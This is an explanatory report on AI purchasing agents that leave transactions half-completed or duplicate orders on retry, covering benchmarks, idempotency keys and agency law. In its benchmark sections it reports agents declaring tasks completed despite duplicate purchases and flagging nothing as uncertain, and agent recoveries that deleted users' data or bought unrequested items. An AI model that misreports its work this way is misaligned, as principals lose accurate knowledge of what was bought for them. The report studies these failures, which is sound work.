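# When an AI agent's half-completed transaction binds its principal

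## What a half-completed agent transaction is

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by calling other services, such as a shop's checkout, an airline's booking system or a bank. People and firms now use such agents to buy, book and pay. A transaction is half-completed when a task of several steps stops partway, leaving some steps in effect while others have failed, have been done twice or have an unknown outcome. This creates a technical problem, because the agent may not know which steps went through, and a legal one, because the steps that did may bind the person who gave the instruction.

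Suppose that three weeks before a conference, Maya tells her agent to book a flight, a conference ticket and a hotel room for at most $1,500 in total, with at most $450 for the room. The agent buys a nonrefundable flight from the airline for $620. It then asks the ticket seller for a $380 ticket, but the request times out before an answer arrives, so the agent tries again. Both requests reach the seller, which issues two tickets and charges $760. The agent looks for a hotel last, and none has a room for $450 or less.

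| Step | Planned | What happened | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | $620 | Bought, nonrefundable | $620 |
| Conference ticket | $380 | Bought twice | $760 |
| Hotel | $450 | No room at that price | $0 |
| Total | $1,450 | | $1,380 |

Maya has spent $1,380, which is within her budget, but she has no usable trip. A program that checked only the budget would not detect the problem.

The duplicate ticket also leaves Maya too little money for a room. The original plan came in $50 under the cap. Now only $120 is left, so if a $450 room came free tomorrow, booking it would bring the total to $1,830, which is over the cap. If the ticket seller refunded one ticket in full, her spending would fall to $1,000 and she could afford the room again.

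Nobody in this story cheated. The airline sold a seat, the ticket seller filled two orders with two tickets, and the hotels were full. The case also differs from the one that usually comes up when people worry about agents with money. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with $5,000 to plan a family vacation. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that drops the checked bags. Every step there was completed, and the agent chose badly. Maya's agent chose nothing absurd, and what she lacks is the rest of the set. (The line is not perfectly clean. A careful human assistant would probably have looked for a room before buying a flight that nobody refunds.)

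### Two meanings of "transaction"

Programmers and lawyers both use the word, and they mean nearly opposite things by it.

In a database, a transaction is a group of operations that happens wholly or not at all. For example, a transfer of $100 between two accounts at one bank takes the money from one account and then adds it to the other. If the machine failed between these operations, the money would vanish, so the database keeps both changes provisional until it can make them together. The commit is the moment when the changes take effect. If something goes wrong before then, the database performs a rollback, which returns it to its state before the transaction began. After the commit, the database can no longer roll back the transfer. The bank can send the $100 back, but that is a second transfer, and the account history will show both.

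In law, a transaction is a dealing between parties that may create obligations, and these may arise one at a time. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), the model law that governs most online contracts in the United States, loosely defines a transaction as an action or set of actions between two or more persons in the conduct of business, commercial or governmental affairs, and does not require the set to be complete.

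Maya is the principal, the person or firm for whom the agent acts and whom its acts may bind. The airline and the ticket seller are counterparties, the other parties to her deals. No hotel became one. An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other side can turn it into a contract by agreeing to it, and acceptance is that agreement. Breach is a failure, without legal excuse, to do what the contract requires. To avoid a contract is to cancel it by legal right because of a defect in how the parties made it, such as a mistake. If Maya refuses to pay for the second ticket, she may be in breach and owe the seller money, but if the law lets her avoid that purchase, she owes nothing under it.

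In law, an "agent" is someone who acts for a principal with that principal's authority. Software does not become one merely because its makers call it an agent.

The airline's booking system very likely uses database transactions, so that a seat leaves the inventory at the same instant a booking appears. The ticket seller's system probably works the same way. But the two systems commit separately, and no database holds both records. When the hotel search fails, nothing can return the airline's system to the state it was in before Maya's agent called.

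The whole trip would be all-or-nothing only if the airline held the seat, turning away other buyers, until the ticket seller and a hotel had answered too, and all three then committed on a shared signal. Programmers know how to do this among machines that one organisation controls, but three companies that do not know they are part of the same trip have little reason to try. Some merchants offer a partial substitute, such as a fare hold or a room with free cancellation, usually at extra cost.

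The law divides the trip the same way. Only Maya's instruction to her agent treats the purchases as one trip. The airline agreed to fly her and she agreed to pay, and neither promise depends on her having somewhere to sleep. So the lack of a room doesn't put the airline or the ticket seller in breach. If she had bought the flight, ticket and room as a package from one seller at one price, a single contract would have covered all three, and the seller would have been responsible for the missing room. Because her agent bought them separately, Maya bore the risk of getting some without the others, at least initially.

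That was already true of people who booked their own travel in several browser tabs. But a person whose payment page freezes will often look for a confirmation email or check the card account before paying again, whereas an agent can send the second request within seconds, even while its principal is asleep.

### What consumer agents can buy in late 2026

People already use products advertised to handle errands like Maya's. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in September 2026, and *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as an agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user. OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots. *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, describes Dots as always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI lists travel arrangements among their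 jobs, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Most of the 4,000 apps are separate systems that commit transactions independently of one another.

Payment came a little later, on November 13, 2026, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It was OpenAI's second attempt at letting agents pay; Wagman notes that the company had shelved an in-chat checkout earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that both keeps users' real card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. It opened to Dots users in the United States with a Pro subscription.

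*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, which stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the merchant nor the agent sees the real card details. Merchants still control pricing, delivery and returns, and users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

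Muse works on a similar principle. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported that it can check out at stores on Shopify's platform through the company's Shop Pay service. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), a user can ask for a gift, close the app and leave Muse comparing options, but the agent has to come back to the user at checkout. Meta says that each purchase needs its own approval, even when the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method.

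Both of the best-known consumer agents stop for human approval before they pay, but this would have given Maya limited protection, because each approval covers one purchase and her problem lies in the combination. If her agent had used a wallet of this kind, she would have seen a screen correctly showing one flight at $620 and approved it. The next screen would have correctly shown one conference ticket at $380. Neither would have needed to mention hotels. A retry that required fresh approval would have given her a chance to notice the duplicate, but a retry sent under the first approval would not.

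Her instruction also seems to go slightly beyond what these products now allow, because she named a goal and a cap and left the rest to the agent. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to eventually let users set spending limits, categories or time periods and approve purchases in advance.

The approval screens also have a legal use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a survey of US law on purchasing agents, notes that UETA, which 49 of the 50 states have adopted, sometimes lets an individual avoid a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. A confirmation prompt provides that opportunity, and the Forum cites this as one reason many of these platforms still do not operate wholly on their own.

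Some merchants refuse to deal with agents at all. In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), a statement of November 11, United Airlines said it would bar unauthorised personal AI agents from its website and app, and from booking through travel agencies and aggregators. Among its reasons were unintended purchases and federal rules that require a human to acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances. Even a correctly booked trip therefore includes a step the agent cannot take. Amazon also blocks Muse, as Albu reported. But CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* describes many consumers turning to Muse and Dots for tasks that include purchases.

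These refusals can also leave a transaction half-completed, because an agent may meet one in the middle of a task. If Maya's airline had turned her agent away at the start, she would have lost nothing. If the agent had already bought the conference ticket, she would have held a ticket to an event she could not reach. OpenAI has warned that merchants' risk systems may mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for fraud and decline or cancel it, as Constantin reported. A cancellation can be worse than a decline because it can come after the agent has bought other things on the assumption that the first purchase was settled.

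### What Maya needs to know

She first needs to find out what happened, which is harder than the table above suggests. Her agent's log may show a flight, a failed request and one ticket, while the ticket seller's records show two good orders and her card account shows three charges, two of them identical. Someone has to reconcile these records before anyone can decide what to do.

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that agents of this kind can "probably" enter into binding transactions for the people who use them. She seems to be bound to the flight, since she wanted one and the price was within her limit. But she wanted only one conference ticket, and whether she is bound to the second depends on whose act the retry was and what the seller could have known about it.

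She may still be able to reverse some of what binds her, through the merchant's consent, the card's dispute process or a right to avoid the contract. The $620 fare is marked "nonrefundable", which may or may not rule out a refund. The extra $380 seems the most likely to be refunded, although a second ticket that works is not defective.

Someone has to bear the loss from whatever she cannot reverse, and the default does not favour her. Aaron Painter, head of the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat a purchase as the customer's responsibility once the customer has authorised an AI to act. Painter is one executive with a product to sell, and others who could bear the loss include the agent's provider, the merchant and the payment company. For purchases that stay within the spending limit but miss what the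 user wanted, Wagman writes that "no rule decides among them today".

The agent could easily have prevented the problem in this case by looking for a room before it bought the flight, and by asking the ticket seller about the first order before it sent a second. The open questions are who should have made sure that it did, and whether the same precautions would work for a task with thirty steps.

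## How transactions stop halfway and how retries duplicate them

Maya's agent could tell that her hotel search had failed, but her ticket order failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell whether she now had a ticket.

A transaction that visibly fails can leave a task unfinished, but agents rarely make it worse. A missing response leads to duplicates, because the obvious next step is to try again. Checking with the seller before retrying often prevents them, but not if the first order hasn't yet reached the seller when the agent asks.

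### The faults one by one

An agent places an order by sending a request over a network. The seller's system normally replies with an acknowledgement, a message confirming the result. If no reply arrives within a set time, the agent's software stops waiting and reports a timeout, which does not indicate whether the order went through.

The simplest explanation is that the seller's system never executed the request. Either the request was lost on the way, or the system crashed before acting on it. In that case, Maya has no ticket, and ordering again is the right thing to do.

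In a lost acknowledgement, the seller's system receives the order, issues the ticket and charges $380, but the confirmation never reaches the agent. If the agent orders again, it buys a second ticket.

A late commit falls in between. The request sits in a queue, perhaps because tickets have just gone on sale, and takes effect after the agent has stopped waiting. Maya has no ticket when the request times out, but she has one a minute later, whatever the agent does in the meantime.

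Many message systems resend any message whose delivery they cannot confirm, so a seller's system may receive the same order twice and record two sales. The agent sees no error and has no reason to look further, because it sent one order and received one confirmation. Whether the second sale is also a second contract in law is a separate question.

A batch can stop partway through. Suppose Maya's firm had wanted four tickets in a single request, and the seller's system issued two before it failed. Repeating the whole request would bring the total to six. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that the reply may even report success. An agent that checks only whether an order exists would then not notice that two tickets were missing.

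Finally, the agent's own code can fail even when the network works. Many agents write short programs that make several calls in a row. If a program adds a ticket to the cart, saves a billing address and then crashes on an error in its third line (an exception), the first two changes stand. After receiving the error message, the agent often rewrites the program and runs it again from the top.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Tickets if it stops | Tickets if it orders again |
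|---|---|---|---|
| Request never executed | Timeout | 0 | 1 |
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | 1 | 2 |
| Late commit | Timeout | 1, after a delay | 2 |
| Request delivered twice | Confirmation | 2 | No reason to |
| Batch of four, half executed | Timeout | 2 | 6 |
| Exception in the agent's code | Error message | Whatever it bought before the crash | That, plus whatever the new program buys |

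For an order of one ticket, the three timeouts look identical. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested whether agents could tell such cases apart. Li built a benchmark called LIMBO, in which agents do office tasks such as billing customers on six simulated services. The benchmark injects faults and keeps a hidden ledger of what took effect. Li compared pairs of cases that differed only in whether the timed-out request had gone through. The agent's first move was the same in 87% of pairs. When Li ran a single case twice, the first moves matched 82% of the time, so the agents evidently could not tell whether the request had gone through.

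*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) works through the risks of each move open to the agent. If the agent orders again, Maya may have two tickets. If it assumes the order went through, she may have none. If it requests a refund, the refund may be for something it never bought, and if it abandons the task, she may be left with a ticket she doesn't know about. Waiting avoids these risks, but the agent still doesn't know whether the order went through. Inside a database, the machines involved run a recovery procedure that resolves this kind of doubt, but a ticket seller runs no such procedure with Maya's agent.

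### Why checking first can fail

Suppose that after the timeout, the agent looks up Maya's orders and orders again only if it finds none. Suppose also that the seller's order list is always up to date. The timeline below shows what happens if the first request was lost and what happens if it is stuck in a queue.

| Time | What the agent does and sees | If the first request vanished | If the first request is in a queue |
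|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Orders one ticket | Nothing reaches the seller | The request starts waiting |
| 10:00:30 | Timeout | No ticket | No ticket yet |
| 10:00:40 | Looks up Maya's orders, finds none | No ticket | No ticket yet |
| 10:00:45 | Orders again, receives a confirmation | One ticket, $380 | One ticket, $380 |
| 10:01:30 | Nothing | One ticket, $380 | The first request goes through: two tickets, $760 |

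The agent's column is the same in both situations. The agent did everything a sensible person would do, but Maya still paid $760 in one of them.

Waiting longer before looking would not have guaranteed exactly one ticket. Li proves that no rule based on checking can do so when the seller offers no other protection and nobody knows how long a request can remain in progress. Suppose a rule chooses the agent's next action using only what the agent has observed, and always gets Maya a ticket within some time *T* of the timeout when the first request has vanished. Only a second order can get her a ticket in that situation, so the rule must order again before *T* runs out.

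Now suppose the first request is delayed by more than *T* instead. The agent sees a timeout and then lookups that find nothing, exactly as if the request had been lost, so it follows the same rule and orders again. Then the late request goes through, and Maya has two tickets.

*T* can be any length. An agent that waits an hour before reordering is safe if the delay is ten minutes, but not if it is two hours. The argument doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, so it also applies to better models.

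There are ways around the proof, but each has a drawback. The agent can leave the job unfinished and tell Maya that it doesn't know whether she has a ticket. Or the seller can publish a limit, Δ, on how long a request may remain in progress. The agent then waits for Δ, plus the time a new order takes to appear in the lookup, and checks once. In Li's tests, when late requests always landed 90 seconds after the agent sent them, waiting 120 seconds achieved exactly one execution in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait achieved it in only 84%, and the average episode took 50 minutes. According to Li, few real services publish such a limit.

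A better lookup could also help. According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), an agent can safely retry an unprotected request only if it knows that the first attempt has ended, had no effect, and cannot take effect later. A lookup that returns "not found" establishes none of these. To rule out a later effect, the seller's system would have to recognise the first request if it arrived late and reject it, which requires some mark on the request itself.

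### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is such a mark. Before its first order, Maya's agent generates a random identifier and attaches it to the request. If it has to order again, it attaches the same identifier. The seller's system carries out at most one order per key, and answers any repeat with the result of the original. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, like pressing a lift button that is already lit.)

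In the timeline above, the second order would arrive at 10:00:45 with its key, and the seller's system would issue a ticket and record the key. When the late request arrived at 10:01:30 with the same key, the system would find the key in its records and return the existing order, so Maya would have one ticket for $380. The outcome would be the same if the late request arrived first.

Li gives a short proof that this works. Every copy of the order carries the same key, so at most one copy takes effect, and the agent keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one does. The agent no longer needs to know which fault occurred. Keys also cover the request that arrives twice, since both copies carry the same key. They cover a half-executed batch only if the receiver resumes the batch where it stopped.

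The agent has to create the key itself before it sends the first request. If the seller issued the key, the message carrying it could get lost like any other. Trofimov and Novikov notice this weakness in a newer feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents call outside services. The feature gives the agent a handle for checking on a long-running job, but the handle can be lost before it reaches the agent, so the feature only moves the uncertainty one request earlier. Adding a key at the retry does not help either, because the original request does not carry it.

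Most of the work falls to the receiver. Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the documentation of a large payment company, gives an idea of what is involved:

- **Remembering the result.** In the older version of its interface, Stripe saves the first response for each key and replays it on every retry. This includes server errors, so an agent that retries after an error with the same key gets the same error back. In the newer version, Stripe tries to finish the failed work instead.
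- **Comparing the contents.** If a repeated key arrives with different details, such as a new amount, Stripe returns an error. Otherwise an agent that accidentally reused a key could receive a confirmation for the wrong purchase.
- **Handling simultaneous copies.** The system must check and record the key in one indivisible step. If two copies arrive together and both checks run before either copy is on record, the buyer gets two tickets despite the key.
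- **Keeping the key long enough.** Stripe's older interface may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeat as a new request.

How long services retain idempotency keys varies a good deal. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes for the billing company's API. That covers a retry within seconds, but not one by an agent that hits a timeout at midnight, leaves the problem for its principal, and tries again the next morning.

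Not every seller requires or accepts keys. Shopify requires a key when an agent completes or cancels a checkout. Agentic Commerce's *Checkout*, the reference for an interface that merchants can implement for purchases through ChatGPT, lists the key as optional. In that interface, the agent first opens a checkout session, which buys nothing, and then completes it. A second attempt to complete the same session returns a conflict error, so the session number gives some of the same protection as a key. However, an agent that loses track of the session and opens a new one would get no such error and could buy the ticket again.

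Agents also can't easily find out which services accept keys. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers, where a tool is a single operation such as "create order". The standard labels let a server mark a tool as safe to repeat, but have no field for a key. A tool can take a key as an ordinary input, so an agent has to check each tool's inputs to find out. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, and 47% of the rest had no standard labels.

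### How often agents create duplicates

The full LIMBO study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. Each task ended with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Li counted a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it, reasoning that the double charge had still happened.

When an acknowledgement was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the service carried out the request but returned a server error, the rates were 8% for the frontier models and 47% for the weaker ones.

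When the original request was still in flight, the same frontier models created duplicates in 56% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, at 72%. Not retrying protected agents from duplicates. Of the 84 episodes in which the agent never resent the request, 99% ended with a single execution. Waiting without a known time limit before retrying did not help. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then retried created a duplicate, mostly because they assumed the sale would already have happened and only the lookup was delayed, when the sale itself could still be pending.

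On redelivery, where one request arrives twice, the frontier models' rate was 74%. The six models were within a percentage point of one another, which makes sense because the agent sees a normal confirmation and has no sign of a problem to reason about.

Li then changed the services so that every request that was unsafe to repeat could carry a key, and described the option in each tool's documentation. The four models in this comparison attached keys in 98% of episodes, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the late-commit episodes, agents retried with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the retry.

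Some of Li's smaller findings seem just as relevant to Maya. Services with no lookup had fewer duplicates (13%) than services with one (28% to 31%), because agents usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check, but trusted an out-of-date or premature answer when they could. Adding software that announced it would verify before any retry raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicates on late commits from 50% to 71%. The model had asked the operator in some of those cases, but mostly stopped doing so once the software was added.

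Many programming libraries also resend failed requests automatically, without notifying the model. When Li imitated this, the share of episodes in which each action ran exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. If Maya's purchase were duplicated this way, her agent's record would show only one order.

She shouldn't expect the agent to tell her, either, and would probably find out from her card statement. In LIMBO's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

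These figures may somewhat understate how often agents make duplicate purchases. Li's instructions said that each purchase must happen exactly once, but Maya only asked for "a" conference ticket, as people do. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. Most of the rise on the resolvable faults came from the weaker models.

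*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recovered from a fault in tasks they could complete when nothing went wrong. When an acknowledgement was lost, two commercial models recovered only 33% of the time with keys attached, because most of the simulated services ignored the keys. The rate was 97% when every service honoured them. Keys did not help when a change with several parts, such as an update to a database's structure, failed in the middle. On four tasks of that kind, the agents never recovered with either plain retries or keys on each call. Checking first gave a recovery rate of 26%, with all the recoveries on one task. LIMBO's more favourable results for batches depend on services that could resume a batch under its key, which is a demanding requirement for a seller.

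RetryBench tests whether a model picks the right key when it sees more than one. The test gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request, its original key, and a useless second key. Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the useless one was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra got all 40 right under every label. The weakness appeared in only one model and in an artificial setting, but an agent's history can easily contain keys from other purchases.

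Results also depend heavily on the form of the test. In a side experiment that allowed a single decision after a timeout, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 cases. In LIMBO, where it could keep acting, the same model created duplicates in 65% of late-commit episodes. The tasks and settings differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a model that is cautious when allowed one decision may still create duplicates when it can keep acting.

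### When the agent's own code breaks

Those faults were all injected deliberately, so they don't show how often failures occur naturally. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines natural failures in recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate simulated apps for shopping, mail, payments and files. Among 13,988 runs, it found 1,897 programs that had crashed after at least one call meant to change something. In 71% of those cases the agent rewrote the program and made the same calls again.

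They then drew 200 cases at random from a slightly enlarged list, half from models released before 2025 and half from later ones. They replayed each case and saved the state of the apps' databases before the crash, after the crash and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two states shows whether the crashed program changed anything, and comparing the last two shows what the agent's recovery added. Two AI annotators judged whether any of those additions went against the task. They agreed in 169 of the 200 cases, and the researchers settled the rest by checking the databases.

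Database records confirmed a half-completed program in 145 cases, and the outcome was clear in 143. The recovery did harm in 30 of these (21%), and the damage remained at the end in all 30. But older models account for nearly three quarters of the crashes on the list, and weighting for this gives an estimated rate of harm of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something. Four destroyed data unrelated to the crash, for instance by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled earlier. The other six made a new and wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. A monitor that checked only for repeated calls would have caught 75% of the duplications across the whole sample but only 41% of the harmful recoveries. Trofimov and Novikov acknowledge that some of the wrong changes may be ordinary planning mistakes that would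 have happened without a crash.

The estimate is weak evidence about the agents people use now. Of the 143 cases, 56 came from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and 77 came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model in a single configuration. Only 9 of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026. The rate was lower among the newer models, at 15%, but nearly all of that group was gpt-oss-20b. Current frontier models probably crash less often and recover better, but this study can't confirm that. It does show that work can stop halfway without a network fault.

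Trofimov and Novikov also tried keys, in a pilot with 17 of these cases and gpt-oss-20b. They had the model label each operation with an identifier, and software around the model blocked any repeated identifier. There was no detectable benefit. Harmful recoveries went from 6 without the system to 5 with it, and to 7 when they also blocked calls that bypassed the system. The blocking worked, but after rewriting its program the model gave the same operation a new identifier, so the software treated a repeated purchase as a new one.

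This seems to conflict with LIMBO, where agents reused keys almost every time. The most likely explanation is that LIMBO's agents were stronger and were repeating a single request they could still see, while the pilot's small model was regenerating a whole program and had to work out which lines matched which earlier purchases. Either way, it looks safer for the software that runs the model to assign and remember the keys. Li also recommends this, with each intended action given one key, which the model cannot change on a retry.

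That software still needs a way to recognise when two calls come from one intention. It could derive the key from the contents of the call, so that two orders for the same ticket get the same key. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have matched every harmful call in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful cases, depending on how strictly the contents are compared, and in none of the six with a wrong new change. It would also have matched calls that the task required in 30 cases, most of which involved no harm. For example, an agent may empty a cart and then properly add the same product again. If Maya's colleague asked her to buy him a ticket too, a key made from "one ticket, this conference, Maya's card" could block a purchase she wanted.

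### What simulated sellers leave out

LIMBO, AppWorld, UndoBench and RetryBench all use simulated services, so their results are limited evidence about real purchases. Simulation is hard to avoid, because researchers can't have a real airline deliberately lose confirmations, and only a simulation provides a complete record of what took effect.

LIMBO's 56% is the duplicate rate when an order commits late. The chance that an ordinary purchase ends in a duplicate this way is that rate multiplied by the frequency of late commits, which none of the four benchmarks measured. If one ticket order in 10,000 commits late, a 56% rate means about one duplicate in 18,000 orders from this cause. If a seller's queue backs up whenever a popular event goes on sale, the risk is much higher on those days. Li assumed a spread of delays from 40 seconds to two hours. The proof doesn't depend on this assumption,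 but the success rates for waiting do.

Real merchants may also have protections against duplicate orders that outsiders can't see. A ticket seller might reject a second order with the same name and card, or allow one ticket per attendee, without mentioning this in any interface. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed only what services declared about their tools, and they note that a tool may remove duplicates internally. Other merchants' protections may be weaker than documented. RetryBench assumed that the receiver enforces keys perfectly and never tested an expired key, and UndoBench injected only one fault per run.

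The simulated humans were also unusually helpful. LIMBO's operator could see the true state of every failed request and answered correctly within 15 simulated minutes, at any hour. Maya's agent would write to a ticket seller's customer service, whose staff may see the same empty order list as the agent.

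## Why an AI agent's acts count as its principal's

If Maya complains about the second conference ticket, the seller will probably reply that the order came from her account and her card. She can answer that she didn't place it, because she asked for one ticket and her software sent both requests while she was busy with something else. To decide whether she owes the extra $380, we first have to decide whose act the second order was. This is a matter of attribution, the legal rule that treats a system's act as the act of a particular person.

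The software can't be the buyer, since it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. The company that supplies the agent had no use for a conference ticket. That leaves Maya, and lawyers can attribute the purchase to her under two theories. Under the tool theory, the agent is something she used, like a phone, and whatever it does is her own act. Under the agency theory, the software is like an assistant, whose acts bind her if they fall within the authority she gave it or appeared to give it. The two theories give the same result for most purchases, but they can differ when the agent buys something she told it not to buy.

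### The software as a tool

Judges made most of US agency law, and the usual summary of it is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). It defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. Both must be persons, a category that includes companies but not programs. Kleinberger's textbook on agency (2011) applies this rule even to a program that serves as an intermediary.

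The rule makes more sense when applied to something else that can run errands. Suppose Maya trains her dog to carry a basket to the corner shop with money and a note asking for beer. The dog isn't her agent, because it has agreed to nothing and owes her no legal duties, but Maya has still bought the beer.

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's reporter, makes the same argument about software in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. She compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", meaning while pursuing the employee's own business. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic, even if it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. On this view, both of the orders Maya's agent sent were hers, just as they would have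 been if her fax machine had sent one order twice.

Courts faced this problem long before AI shopping agents existed. An early example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in 1972. Bockhorst had let his car insurance lapse. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, 1969, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for a new premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the check without mentioning the accident or when he had received the check. The company's computer, which had not been given either fact, automatically reinstated the policy as of 12:01 a.m. that day, shortly before the accident.

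State Farm argued that its computer's processes had made the reinstatement unavoidable, and that the company had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover. The judge wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the court held State Farm to the reinstated policy.

The decision is weaker support for the tool route than that line suggests. The court found a waiver, which means knowingly giving up a right, and it relied on the fact that several employees knew about the accident by October 6, before the notice went out on October 10. By contrast, nobody on Maya's side knew about the second order when it went out. The judge also reasoned that a computer acts only on the information and directions that people supply. That was a fair description of an insurer's computer in 1969, but it is less accurate for a model that chooses its own next step after a timeout.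 The court's refusal to treat the computer as a separate person still applies to AI agents.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt booked on that basis, but the airline declined to refund the difference because its policy excluded requests made after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars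 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The holding is narrow. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by a careless and misleading statement, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether software had made a contract. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but failed to produce them, so the tribunal found no contractual defence. The case was a small claim, decided on written submissions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message sent to other law academics five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

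Both decisions also went against a company that had used its own system to deal with its customers. Maya, by contrast, is a customer who rents her agent from a company whose code she can't inspect, so it seems less obvious that the agent's mistakes count as hers. Treating the agent as her tool probably still makes them hers, but these two cases don't establish that.

### The software as an assistant

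Authority may still matter even if the law doesn't recognise software as an agent. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that the Restatement qualifies its position with the words "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as the technology changes. Treating software as an agent, rather than a tool, would also let a principal argue that the act went beyond what she allowed. We can see how much that argument would help Maya by imagining a human assistant with the same instructions in place of her software.

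Maya's assistant has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what Maya has told him that she wants him to take that action. He clearly has it for the $620 flight. The hotels were full, but he didn't know that when he bought the flight, and a court looks at what he could reasonably believe at that time. Maya could have limited his authority by telling him to buy the flight only if he found a room.

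She might reply that any sensible person would have understood that without being told. Authority does include what an instruction implies. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give the example of an assistant whose boss wants a document delivered to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that he probably had authority to choose the expensive option because the matter was urgent and he had no other guidance. Maya's instruction similarly left the order of the bookings open. Buying the flight first may have been careless, but an assistant could reasonably think she would want the fare before it went up.

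It is harder to say whether the assistant has authority to buy the second ticket. Suppose his first order seems to fail, so he checks Maya's account, finds nothing and orders again. If the first order was only stuck in a queue, he is mistaken, but he still reasonably believes that Maya wants him to get her a ticket. So he probably has actual authority for the second order, even though it leaves her with two tickets. If he reorders without checking, as Maya's agent did, his belief is less reasonable and his authority is doubtful.

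Now suppose he had booked a room at $480, $30 over the limit Maya had plainly stated. He would have had no actual authority, but she might still owe the hotel for the room because of apparent authority. This exists when the other party reasonably believes that someone is authorised to act for the principal and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did, so the assistant's own assurances don't count.

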